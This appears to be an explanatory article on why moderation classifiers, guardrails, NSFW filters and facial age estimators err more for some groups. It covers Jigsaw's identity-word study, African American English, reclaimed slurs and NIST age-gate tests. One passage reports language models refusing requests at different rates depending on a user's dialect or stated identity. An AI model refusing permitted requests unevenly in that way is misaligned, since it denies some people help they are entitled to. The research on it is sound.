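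The researchers measured the distance on a scale from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that don't overlap. They proved that if this distance is at most ε and only the last layer changes, a new mix can change a group's accuracy by no more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. For example, with a distance of 0.02 and no change in overall accuracy, rebalancing could move the group's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. In their experiments, a group's accuracy depended more on its share of the data when the distance was larger. When the team trained a model to keep the groups' descriptions closer together, the model became less sensitive to the mix, though its sensitivity had been small to begin with.

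Alloula and colleagues present this as an alternative to the usual explanations, such as the idea that additional data most helps the groups a model serves worst. Those explanations failed on some of their medical data. On the toxic comments, however, the groups on which the first model performed worst did gain most, with a correlation of 0.93. This result comes from only one dataset, with six ways of splitting it, but of their datasets it is the most similar to a safety classifier's data.

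A developer can measure the distance before collecting anything. In a test with two large chest X-ray models, it correctly predicted that balancing the data by gender or race would achieve little, while balancing it by type of X-ray would raise accuracy by 2 or 3 points. Alloula and colleagues warn that companies could misuse such results to avoid investing in data about marginalised groups. They also note that a coarse split, such as white and non-white, can hide a group that needs more examples.

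### No examples at all

The scaling formula does not cover groups with no examples. Its first term grows without limit as n_g approaches zero, so Rolf and colleagues apply it only above a minimum, which they set between 50 and 2,500 examples depending on the dataset. Below that minimum, a group's error depends mostly on how much of what the classifier learns from other groups carries over.

Alloula and colleagues show both outcomes with a model that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. Half the digits were red and half green. Further training on only one colour hardly affected the model's accuracy on the other, since colour has nothing to do with whether a number is odd. But when the further training left out either the low or the high digits, accuracy on the missing ones dropped sharply. The team also measured loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, on real datasets.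 A group's loss changed on average about twice as fast when the group's share of the data was below 10 or above 90 percent as it did over the whole range, so the first few examples from a group are often the most useful.

A language or dialect missing from a moderation corpus is likely to resemble the missing digits more than the missing colour. A threat in Hebrew shares few words with a threat in Arabic, although a model already trained on general text in both languages can transfer some of what it learned from one to the other.

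At Meta's request, the consultancy BSR reviewed the company's moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. It reported in 2022 that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. BSR concluded that Meta had removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content, and it named the missing classifier as a cause of the under-removal in Hebrew. The lack of a classifier spared Hebrew speakers some wrongful removals, but it left the people targeted by hostile Hebrew posts with less protection.

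BSR thought that the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, partly because the dialect is less common and partly because reviewers who didn't know it well had labelled some of the training examples. Adding more posts in the dialect, labelled by the same reviewers, would have addressed only the first cause.

Meta introduced a Hebrew classifier after the review. In October 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company wasn't using it on Instagram comments because it lacked enough data for the classifier to work properly there.

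### What targeted collection has achieved

The best-known case of added data reducing errors comes from face analysis. Rolf and colleagues recount that after the 2018 audit of gender classification, companies collected more data on the groups their systems had served badly. Errors for those groups fell, and overall accuracy often rose. This is consistent with the finding that skin tone had little effect by itself, because adding photographs of dark-skinned women also adds variety in faces, hair and make-up. The companies did not run controlled experiments, though, so other changes to the software may have contributed.

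Chen and colleagues expected a similar benefit for a model that predicted book ratings from review text. Its average squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. From fitted curves, they projected that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate the gap, but they did not collect those additional reviews.

A formula fitted to a small sample can give unreliable recommendations for such a collection. Rolf and colleagues simulated the process with a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half about history and half about fantasy. They fitted their curves to the pilot, calculated the mix that should give the lowest error for the worse-served genre, and drew a new training set with that mix. On average, this worked better than an equal split or the population's proportions. But when the new set was eight times as large as the pilot, the recommended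 share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82 percent over ten attempts. A developer with only one pilot sample could easily have received an extreme recommendation.

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, built a moderation classifier called LionGuard because general filters often misread Singlish, the local form of English, which borrows from Malay, Chinese dialects and Tamil. Jessica Foo and Shaun Khoo, who described the system in 2024, collected about 138,000 texts, largely from local online forums, and had large language models label them. By their measurements, LionGuard did 14 percent better than widely used moderation services at separating safe from unsafe texts, and up to 51 percent better at identifying particular kinds of harm. A second version in 2025 added Chinese, Malay and some Tamil.

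LionGuard differs from the general filters in its model, labels and definitions of harm as well as its data, so comparing them can't show how much the local examples contributed. Measuring that would require a controlled comparison between LionGuard and a version of it trained on British or American posts.

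## When group markers are taken for signs of harm

A classifier can also make more mistakes about a group that has plenty of examples in the corpus if most of those examples are harmful. The classifier then uses the group's markers, such as its name, its dialect or its members' faces, as shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that a classifier uses because it correlates with harm in the corpus, even though it does not make an item harmful.

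### How a word gains too much weight

Suppose that 60 percent of comments containing a certain group word are harmful in the corpus, but only 5 percent are harmful in the world. The odds of harm (the harmful share divided by the harmless share) are then 1.5 in the corpus and about 0.053 in the world. A new comment contains the word, but its other words are ten times as likely to appear in a harmless comment as in a harmful one, which divides the odds by ten.

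| | Learned from the corpus | True in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of comments with the word | 60% | 5% |
| Odds of harm, given the word | 1.5 | 0.053 |
| Odds after the other words | 0.15 | 0.0053 |
| Probability of harm | 13% | 0.5% |

A score of 13 percent is below most thresholds, but training on the corpus multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor, 28.5, for every comment that contains the word. If the other words are neutral, the comment scores 60 percent instead of 5, and a service with a threshold of 50 percent flags it. A harmful comment whose other words multiply the odds by five scores 88 percent instead of 21, so the service catches it instead of missing it. The shortcut therefore raises the false-positive rate for comments about the group and lowers their false-negative rate, whereas a shortage of examples can raise both.

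The harmful share of the training examples about this group has to fall. Collecting more comments in the same way, or equal numbers about every group, wouldn't help if most of those about this group were still harmful.

Classifiers that rely on group words can also miss hatred that is expressed without the usual vocabulary. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial moderation services often treat words such as "black" as evidence of hate speech. They also tested the services on ToxiGen, a partly machine-generated dataset with many veiled insults. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 that were harmless. On a larger sample from the same dataset, Perspective flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless sentences but missed 75.4 percent of the toxic ones. The companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't trace these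 errors to particular examples.

### Identity words in Wikipedia comments

The best-known demonstration is *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), from Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective. It used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that annotators had labelled as toxic or not. Early classifiers trained on these comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments.

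The last column below estimates what share of the comments containing each word were toxic. The estimates are rough because they assume that 9.6 percent of the training comments were toxic, as in the team's test set, and because the published frequencies are rounded.

| Word | Frequency in toxic comments | Frequency in all comments | Estimated toxic share of comments with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
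| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 9% |

In this corpus, "gay" appeared in roughly 640 comments and "atheist" in about 130, yet the estimated toxic share was more than six times as high for "gay". An auditor who only counted mentions would have wrongly worried about "atheist" because it was rarer.

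To test whether this imbalance caused the errors, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages containing the affected words. They took the passages from Wikipedia articles, which are rarely abusive. They had 1,000 passages checked, and 99.5 percent were harmless. For each word, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share down to the corpus average. Based on the figures in the table, around two thirds of the additions were probably for "gay". They also matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier could otherwise have learned that only long texts with these words are harmless.

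The team trained three versions of the classifier, ten times each: one on the original corpus, one with the chosen passages added, and one with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles added. They tested every version on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting 51 identity words into templates. They measured the disparity by adding up the gaps between each word's error rate and the overall rate.

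For false positives, this sum fell from 74.1 to 52.9 with the chosen passages and rose slightly, to 77.7, with the random ones. If the sums cover all 51 words and all ten training runs, the average gap per word fell from about 15 percentage points to 10 with the chosen passages. The sum for false negatives also fell, from 36.7 to 30.7. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The classifier ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 95.9 percent of the time, compared with 96.0 percent before.

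This is strong evidence for part of the common argument. The random passages rule out the possibility that any additional text would have helped, so the make-up of the corpus did cause some of the disparity. But about 70 percent of the false-positive gap remained after the correction. The correction also added harmless examples for the words that had too few of them, rather than equalising the number of comments about each group. The test sentences were short and artificial, so the improvement for real comments could be larger or smaller.

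### African American English

A classifier can treat a dialect as a sign of harm even when the text doesn't mention a group. African American English is a dialect that many Black Americans speak, though not all of them and not in every situation. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective at the time rated "I saw him yesterday" 6 percent toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 percent. In the dialect, the two sentences mean the same thing and the second is not an insult.

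Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets. The first had about 25,000 tweets, which its builders found by starting from 1,000 terms in a hate speech database. Annotators labelled 77 percent of them offensive, 6 percent hate speech and 17 percent neither. The second had about 100,000 tweets, and Zhou and colleagues later used it with the spam removed. Software estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using patterns learned from 60 million tweets with known locations and from census data on who lives in those places.

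| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller corpus: wrongly classed as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller corpus: wrongly classed as harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Smaller corpus: overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Larger corpus: wrongly classed as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger corpus: wrongly classed as harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |
| Larger corpus: overall accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

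The errors follow the pattern in the odds example. Tweets in African American English had far more false positives and fewer false negatives. In the smaller corpus, the classifier was more accurate overall on African American English, because annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive and the classifier usually predicted the same label. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the dialect was well served. Because the dialect is that of the tweet's author, the difference in false negatives means that people abused in white-aligned English get less protection, not that Black authors get more.

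The 46.3 percent is a share of all tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, including some they had labelled hate speech. In the larger corpus, tweets "wrongly classed as harmless" include spam. The dialect software identifies African American English from the words in a tweet, and some of the words most typical of the dialect in these corpora, such as "ass", are ones that annotators often consider offensive. Harmless tweets that the software assigns to African American English may therefore contain more of these words than the dialect normally does.

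The team then ran the classifiers on other tweets, and the one trained on the smaller corpus rated tweets in African American English 38.7 percent likely to be offensive on average, compared with 18.5 percent for tweets in white-aligned English. When the researchers instead grouped tweets by users' race, as reported in a survey, the averages were 20.0 percent for Black users and 13.5 percent for white users. The gap is probably smaller because Black users also write many tweets in standard English. Like Zhou and colleagues, the team had to assume that neither group's tweets were really more toxic.

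Both the choice of tweets and the labels could have produced the shortcut. To examine the labels, Sap and colleagues paid workers to rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. Some workers saw only the tweet, others also learned its likely dialect, and a third group had to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

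| | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Told the dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Told the likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Workers given information about dialect or race gave clearly lower ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone. Only the information about race had a statistically significant effect on whether the workers themselves found a tweet offensive. Some of the change may have come from workers not wanting to seem prejudiced, and three quarters of the workers were white. The experiment shows that annotators can label the same tweets differently when they know more about them. But Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the disparity such labels would remove.

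Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because the false positives in the first table are tweets that the classifier flagged but annotators had not labeled offensive or abusive.

### Dialect and reclaimed words in newer systems

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close on 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool. Researchers will not be able to test it after that date, and Jigsaw is not helping customers move to another service. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, so its closure affects many websites as well as the researchers who used it as a reference.

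Some of the open alternatives have the same problem with dialect. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used open model, and found that its average toxicity score for African American English was 1.8 times as high as for standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. However, a large ratio between two very low scores may not change any decisions.

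Evidence on newer language models comes mostly from tasks related to moderation. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models were more likely to continue a text in standard American English even when it had begun in African American English. The effect was strongest with constructions such as "ain't nobody". *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that the best emotion-detection model it tested wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in African American English than in general American English, and that two models missed joy about four times as often. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two open language models refused requests at different rates depending on whether users stated their identity or signalled it through dialect. These results make it likely that language models used as moderators also misread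 the dialect, but they don't give a false-positive rate for moderation.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, directly tested whether automated systems can tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. They gave 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, to four moderation systems and four general language models, with Perspective for comparison. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Across all the posts, the systems' agreement with the majority judgement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was worst for the slur reclaimed in Black communities, with a negative kappa for nearly every system. WildGuard, an open filter, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs.

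Specialised moderation systems did no better on the whole than general models. The models tested were mostly released in 2024, so current ones may do better. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the specialised systems, because annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, while systems such as WildGuard received only the text. Some of the disagreement between systems and annotators may come from this missing information rather than from the systems treating group markers as signs of harm.

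Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that more data alone won't solve such problems, because African American English is a variety of the language with the most data. But a language can have plenty of data while one of its dialects has little, which weakens the argument. Their comparison of slurs with swearing is more convincing. In an earlier test, all four classifiers recognised that ordinary swearing such as "a great fucking idea" was harmless, but they correctly classified only 18 to 40 percent of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for an online safety company, suggest that classifiers were trained on many harmless examples of swearing but few of reclaimed slurs. If so, the shortcut does come from a lack of data, though the data lacking is a particular kind of harmless example rather than examples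 from the group.

Filters for training data and chatbots also flag text about some groups more often than text about others. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four data filters and three chatbot guardrails on sentences from web pages. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1 percent of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. For Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the figures were 68.3 and 43.6 percent. Both guardrails also flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men, by 11 and 14 percentage points respectively.

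These rates are high because the researchers calculated them only for sentences that at least one of the four data filters had already flagged. They are not false-positive rates, and the sentences about different groups differed in content. For example, Llama Guard flagged 95.9 percent of sentences mentioning Central America. A simple list of sexual terms flagged 99.3 percent of the same sentences, so the guardrail may have reacted to sexual vocabulary rather than the region.

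Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3 percent of those that the guardrails flagged. This figure is not an estimate of how often guardrails are wrong in practice, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students decided whether to remove a text, not whether it was harmful.

### An audit of three sexual-content filters

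An image classifier can use a face as a shortcut, just as a text classifier can use a word. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three "not safe for work" (NSFW) filters that researchers have used to remove sexual images from datasets or the output of image generators.

Two of the filters were trained on labelled images. NSFW-CNN was trained on pictures that a program had collected from the web, and CLIP-classifier on about 242,000 images from LAION-5B, a huge public dataset. CLIP-classifier builds on CLIP, a general model that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers. The third filter, CLIP-distance, also uses CLIP but had no training of its own. It flags an image if its numbers are close enough to those for any of 17 undisclosed sexual concepts. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses this method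 to check its output.

The team ran the filters on two public image collections, labeled by how the people in them looked to annotators. One has about 11,000 captioned web photographs, and the other has about 12,000 everyday scenes. The team kept only images in which everyone appeared to belong to the same category and treated every image as harmless, so any flag counted as a false positive. The table gives the false-positive rates for the web photographs.

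| | NSFW-CNN | CLIP-classifier | CLIP-distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.2% | 18.5% | 5.5% |
| Men | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| Darker skin | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Aged 0–14 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Aged 15–29 | 0.9% | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| Aged 30–64 | 0.4% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.8% |

All three filters flagged women more often than men. CLIP-classifier had the widest gap, 17.9 percentage points on the web photographs. On the everyday scenes, its gap was 4.3 points and the other two filters' gaps were under one point. The web photographs probably include more revealing or suggestive pictures, and if more of these show women than men, that difference explains part of the large gap. However, many of the wrongly flagged women were playing sports, eating or posing for the camera.

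Leu and colleagues also covered random areas of pictures to see which parts affected CLIP-classifier's score. Women's faces affected it most. In one picture, the score depended on a woman's face even though the man beside her was wearing much less. The filter flagged few men, and many of them had features that people associate with women. As a check, the team ran the filters on 11,685 pictures without people, and CLIP-classifier flagged only one.

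These findings are consistent with the filters using women's faces as a shortcut for detecting sexual content. Collections of sexual images probably contain many women, so a woman's face would be correlated with the "sexual" label even though it doesn't make a picture sexual. CLIP-distance, the only filter with no labelled corpus of its own, had the smallest gender gap on everyday scenes, at 0.01 points, but it made other odd mistakes, such as flagging sausages and doughnuts. Nobody has counted the women in the other filters' training data, so the explanation remains unproven.

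Some of the false positives for children had a more obvious trigger, as many of the flagged pictures showed babies who were naked or wearing only a nappy. The researchers could not explain why two of the filters had higher false positive rates for children than for adults.

### Why the result for skin tone is surprising

All three filters flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people, by up to 6.4 percentage points. If a shortage of examples caused the errors, the gap should have run the other way, because image collections usually include fewer darker-skinned people. In the test images, lighter-skinned people outnumbered darker-skinned people by about eight to one.

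Leu and colleagues advise caution because the groups were so unequal in size. But chance is unlikely to explain the largest gap. CLIP-classifier flagged about 20 of 1,048 images of people with darker skin, and it would have flagged almost 90 at the rate for lighter skin.

The mix of men and women might explain some of the difference between skin tones. Suppose that CLIP-classifier flagged 18.5 percent of women and 0.7 percent of men, whatever their skin tone. Women would then have to make up about 43 percent of the lighter-skinned images and 7 percent of the darker-skinned ones to produce the observed rates. Such a large gap in the share of women is possible but would be surprising, and the audit doesn't break down the images by both gender and skin tone.

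A shortcut could also produce this result. If the sexual images in a training corpus mostly show light-skinned people, lighter skin will correlate with the "sexual" label. Being common in the corpus would then increase a group's false positives, whereas premise 3 of the common argument predicts a decrease.

But the filters may still work poorly for people with darker skin, despite the low rate. A filter that has learned little about sexual images of them may give all their pictures low scores, harmless or not. It would then rarely flag a holiday photograph, but it would also miss more of the sexual images, so under-representation would still cause errors, in this case false negatives.

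The audit can't settle this because Leu and colleagues did not measure false-negative rates. Measuring them would have required a reliable collection of sexual images with labels for the people in them, and they knew of none. They also had ethical concerns about downloading and storing such material.

### Reweighting and Google's ensemble

Adding harmless examples, as Dixon and colleagues did, requires a source of them, while reweighting uses the examples a developer already has. Suppose a corpus has 100 comments with a certain word, 60 of them harmful and 40 harmless. To bring the harmful share down to 5 percent, a developer could add 1,100 harmless comments or count each of the 40 harmless ones 28.5 times. But if those 40 comments were all about football, reweighting might teach the classifier that the word is harmless only in comments about football.

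In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) at Google combined reweighting with artificial examples to correct existing classifiers that they could not retrain. They built an ensemble, a combination of several models, by putting a small model with around a thousand adjustable numbers on top of three classifiers. The small model takes the classifiers' scores as input and produces its own scores for hate, violence and other harms.

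The correction has several steps:

1. Train the ensemble on the original data.
2. Measure its average scores for harmless and harmful texts about each group.
3. Use a language model to rewrite the training texts so that every text about one group also exists for the other groups in the same category, such as religion.
4. Draw more training examples from the groups with the worst scores, meaning high scores for harmless texts or low scores for harmful ones.
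5. Train the ensemble again on the new data.

The table compares the corrected ensemble with the first version. Accuracy here means the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises across all thresholds how well a classifier finds harmful texts without flagging harmless ones. The last column is the average variance of the scores when only the group in a text changes.

| | Accuracy, original test texts | Accuracy, texts rewritten for all groups | Variance between groups |
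|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | −1.8% | +13.9% | −66.2% |
| Violence | −0.1% | +12.8% | −61.9% |

Because variance uses squared differences, a fall of 66 percent means the typical difference between groups' scores shrank by about 42 percent. After the correction, the hate score for a question about advice for someone coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02, while the score for a request for a threatening letter to Latinos rose from 0.11 to 0.94. Correcting the shortcut can therefore reduce both false positives and false negatives.

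These gains came from the rewritten texts and the reweighting together, not from the ensemble, since the version before the correction was also an ensemble. The published comparison doesn't separate the effects of rewriting and reweighting. The researchers also made the test texts with the same methods as the training texts, so the improvement may be smaller for comments that people write themselves.

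The small losses in accuracy on the original test texts may overstate how much accuracy would be lost on other texts. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data is likely to have the same imbalance. If most of its texts with the word "gay" are toxic, a classifier that treats the word as a sign of toxicity will score higher than one that doesn't. Some of that advantage may disappear on texts from other sources.

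Both teams began with a list of identity words or groups, but a developer can't easily list everything that marks a dialect. Correcting one shortcut may also leave another in place. Zhou and colleagues' retraining, for example, helped with tweets that mention minorities but hardly changed the gap between Black and white authors.

Systems that follow a written policy are easier to adjust, because a developer can change the policy without retraining. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the instructions for ShieldGemma, Google's open filter, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average violation probability the filter assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the filter also became more likely to miss real insults. Similar instructions made two of the general language models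 worse.

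## One threshold for everyone: the case of facial age estimation

A classifier can have different error rates for different groups even if it has learned no false sign of harm and ranks the members of each group well. This can happen when one threshold applies to everyone but scores tend to be slightly higher, or vary more, for one group than for another. Facial age estimation is a good test case because the software's estimate and the correct answer are both ages in years, and because NIST has compared dozens of algorithms on the same photographs.

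### One gate, unequal errors

An age check lets through anyone whose estimated age is at or above a threshold and asks everyone else for more proof, such as an identity document. A minor who passes is a false negative, and an adult who is asked for more proof is a false positive. Services often set the threshold well above the legal limit, for instance at 25 when the limit is 18, so that only a large overestimate lets a minor through.

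The table compares three invented groups. For group A, the estimates are right on average and have a standard deviation of 3 years, so about two thirds of them fall within 3 years of the true age. For group B, they have the same spread but are 1.5 years too high on average. For group C, they are right on average but have a standard deviation of 4 years.

| | Group A | Group B (too high) | Group C (more spread out) |
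|---|---|---|---|
| 17-year-olds who pass a gate at 18 | 37% | 57% | 40% |
| 17-year-olds who pass a gate at 25 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 22-year-olds stopped by a gate at 25 | 84% | 69% | 77% |

The percentages assume that the estimates follow a bell curve. The average estimate for 17-year-olds in group A is 17, so a threshold of 18 is a third of a standard deviation above the average, and 37 percent of estimates exceed it. In group B, the average estimate for 17-year-olds is 18.5, which is above the threshold.

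In both group A and group B, the software gives a random 22-year-old a higher age estimate than a random 17-year-old from the same group 88 percent of the time. An auditor who measured only how well the software ranks people by age within each group, for instance with AUC, would find no disparity.

Raising the gate from 18 to 25 shrinks the gap between groups A and B from 20 percentage points to about 1, but the ratio grows from 1.5 to 4. The higher gate also burdens young adults, because it stops most 22-year-olds. The shift leaves group B's minors with less protection, but its young adults have to show a document less often.

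Group C performs almost the same as group A at the lower threshold but worst at the higher one. A 17-year-old is estimated to be over 25 only when the error is more than eight years, and errors that large are more common in group C because its estimates vary more. A developer who checked only whether the average estimate was right for each group would miss this.

### What NIST found

Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) published the first results of NIST's current age estimation tests in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* and have updated them regularly. The August 2025 edition covers 33 algorithms. To compare groups, NIST used portraits taken at US immigration offices, with records of each person's age, sex and country of birth. It sorted 34 countries into six regions as a stand-in for ethnicity and split each region by sex, which gave twelve groups.

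The table shows the share of 17-year-olds whom three companies' algorithms estimated to be 25 or older. Each algorithm is its company's newest entry in that edition.

| Region of birth | Regula, girls | Regula, boys | Yoti, girls | Yoti, boys | Dermalog, girls | Dermalog, boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa | 9% | 3% | 14% | 4% | 14% | 5% |
| East Africa | 7% | <1% | 11% | 1% | 11% | 7% |
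| South Asia | 3% | 1% | 12% | 2% | 26% | 9% |
| South-East Asia | 2% | 1% | 14% | 3% | 30% | 8% |
| East Asia | 1% | <1% | 12% | 2% | 29% | 5% |
| Eastern Europe | 2% | <1% | 5% | 1% | 31% | 6% |

West African girls were the group most likely to pass for 25 of the 33 algorithms, and East European boys were the least likely to pass, also for 25. But Dermalog's algorithm did worst on East European girls, and one from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology did worst on East Asian boys. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, because NIST had only 316 pictures of West African boys aged 17. Yoti's result for that group has a margin of error of 2 percentage points either way.

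The difference between the sexes is more consistent. Among all 14- to 17-year-olds, 30 of the 33 algorithms let through a larger share of girls than of boys at an age threshold of 25. Yoti's newest algorithm passed 5.6 percent of girls and 0.8 percent of boys.

Age has an even larger effect. On average across the twelve groups, Regula's algorithm classified 0.1 percent of 14-year-olds, 2.4 percent of 17-year-olds and 12 percent of 20-year-olds as 25 or older. A test sample with mostly 17-year-olds from one group and mostly 14-year-olds from another would therefore show a large disparity even if the software treated both groups alike. The table avoids this problem by comparing people of the same age.

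The results only partly match the invented example. When NIST raised the gate from 25 to 28, an early algorithm from the Czech Technical University passed 2.5 percent of girls aged 14 to 17, down from 10 percent, and 0.6 percent of boys, down from 3.9 percent. The gap between girls and boys shrank while the ratio grew from 2.6 to about 4, as in the example. For Yoti's newest algorithm, though, both the gap and the ratio shrank, the ratio from about 7 to about 5. Real estimates don't follow a neat bell curve, so a developer has to measure the effect of a higher gate instead of assuming it. At the higher gate, Yoti's algorithm also stopped 15 percent of adults, up from 9 percent, with every age from 18 to 71 counted equally.

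An algorithm with a low average error can still make many errors at the gate. In July 2025, Yoti's algorithm had the lowest average error of any for ages 13 to 16, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*. Yet across the twelve groups, it let through an average of 6.7 percent of 17-year-olds at a gate of 25, compared with 1.9 percent for Idemia's newest algorithm. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that average error is the wrong measure for age checks because it does not count large overestimates.

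Algorithms have improved since then. Biometric Update reports that in NIST's May 2026 update, a new Dermalog algorithm passed the smallest share of minors at a gate of 25, at 1.7 percent with a margin of 1 point. The company's previous algorithm had passed 15 percent of 17-year-olds on average, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same people. There is still no single best algorithm. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026) reports that the rankings change with the demographic group, the weight given to each age, the image resolution and the gate.

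### Do thin data explain the pattern?

A shortage of examples could cause both a wider spread and a shift. If a photograph gives a model only uncertain clues about age, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error lies closer to the average age in the training data. In a simple version, the estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × age suggested by the face + (1 − w) × average age in the corpus

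w = S² ÷ (S² + s²)

Here S is the standard deviation of the ages in the corpus, and s is the standard deviation of the error in the facial clues. If the ages in the corpus average 35 with a standard deviation of 10, and the clues have an error of 3 years, then w is 100 ÷ 109, or 0.917. The average estimate for a 17-year-old is 0.917 × 17 + 0.083 × 35 = 18.5, which is 1.5 years too high. For a group where training has reduced the error in the clues to 1.5 years, the average estimate for a 17-year-old is 17.4.

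The same pull makes age estimates too low for people who are older than the average. NIST's results for an algorithm from the German company Cognitec fit this pattern. From age 14 to 21, it overestimated the age of West African women and girls more than that of any other group. At 45, it gave West African women the lowest estimates of any group relative to their true age. The algorithm may therefore have had less reliable information about their age than about other people's. Training data with few West African women's faces would have that effect, but so would photographs in which the signs of age are harder to see.

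Hanaoka and colleagues expected disparities to differ between algorithms because people widely believe that AI models do worse on groups under-represented in their training data, and because most developers train on collections they curate or own. They did not test this explanation. NIST runs each algorithm as a black box and doesn't ask what it was trained on.

The British government's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* attributes the differences by gender, skin tone and ethnicity to gaps in the data. Developers struggle to fill these gaps because collecting pictures of children is expensive and raises legal and ethical problems. According to POST, the research office of the UK Parliament, the study identifies a lack of good, representative data as the main barrier to accuracy and fairness, and concludes that the market is unlikely to solve the problem alone. But the study relied on published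 research, expert consultations and legal advice, not on an experiment. It also predicts that some limits on accuracy will remain even with better data.

Thin training data explains the results for girls less well. Women and girls are about half the population and are common in photographs, yet nearly every algorithm put more girls than boys past the gate by overestimating their ages. Make-up could be part of the reason. Hanaoka and colleagues list cosmetics among the factors that can affect age estimation, but did not measure their effect. Dermalog's results are also hard to explain this way. If thin data were the only cause, the German company would have to have less training data on East European girls than on West African girls, which is possible but would be surprising.

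Yoti, a British company that sells age checks to online services, discloses more about its data than NIST's tests reveal. Yoti (2025) describes the data it used to build and test its model and reports accuracy by age, gender and skin tone. Yoti (2022) says it balanced its data for 6- to 12-year-olds by skin tone and gender from the start, and attributes small departures from its trend of rising accuracy to changes in the demographic mix of its training and test data. In 2020, Yoti's highest errors were for women with darker skin, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti publishes demographic data for Age Scan accuracy*.

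NIST tested two Yoti algorithms, from September 2023 and July 2025, so its results show how the disparities changed as the software improved. At a gate of 25, the share of 17-year-olds who passed fell from 11 to 6.7 percent on average. It fell for every group of girls, but unevenly, from 19 to 5 percent among East European girls and from 24 to 14 percent among West African girls. NIST measures inequality between groups with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all groups have the same rate. It was 0.46 for both versions.

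Neurotechnology's two algorithms changed much more. The October 2023 version estimated 84 percent of West African boys aged 17 to be 25 or older, and the July 2024 version only 10 percent. For East Asian boys, the rate barely changed, from 36 to 37 percent. Both tests used the same photographs, so neither the photographs nor the boys' faces made the first result for West African boys unavoidable. NIST does not know whether the company added pictures, changed the model or corrected its output.

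Even complete counts of the training pictures would not show whether a shortage of pictures caused a group's high error, because the group might also have worse photographs or faces that reveal age less clearly. To separate these causes, a company would have to retrain its model on different mixes of people, as researchers did with the toxic comments and skin lesions. It would also have to vary the ages within each group, because thousands of adult faces may do little to improve estimates for 17-year-olds.

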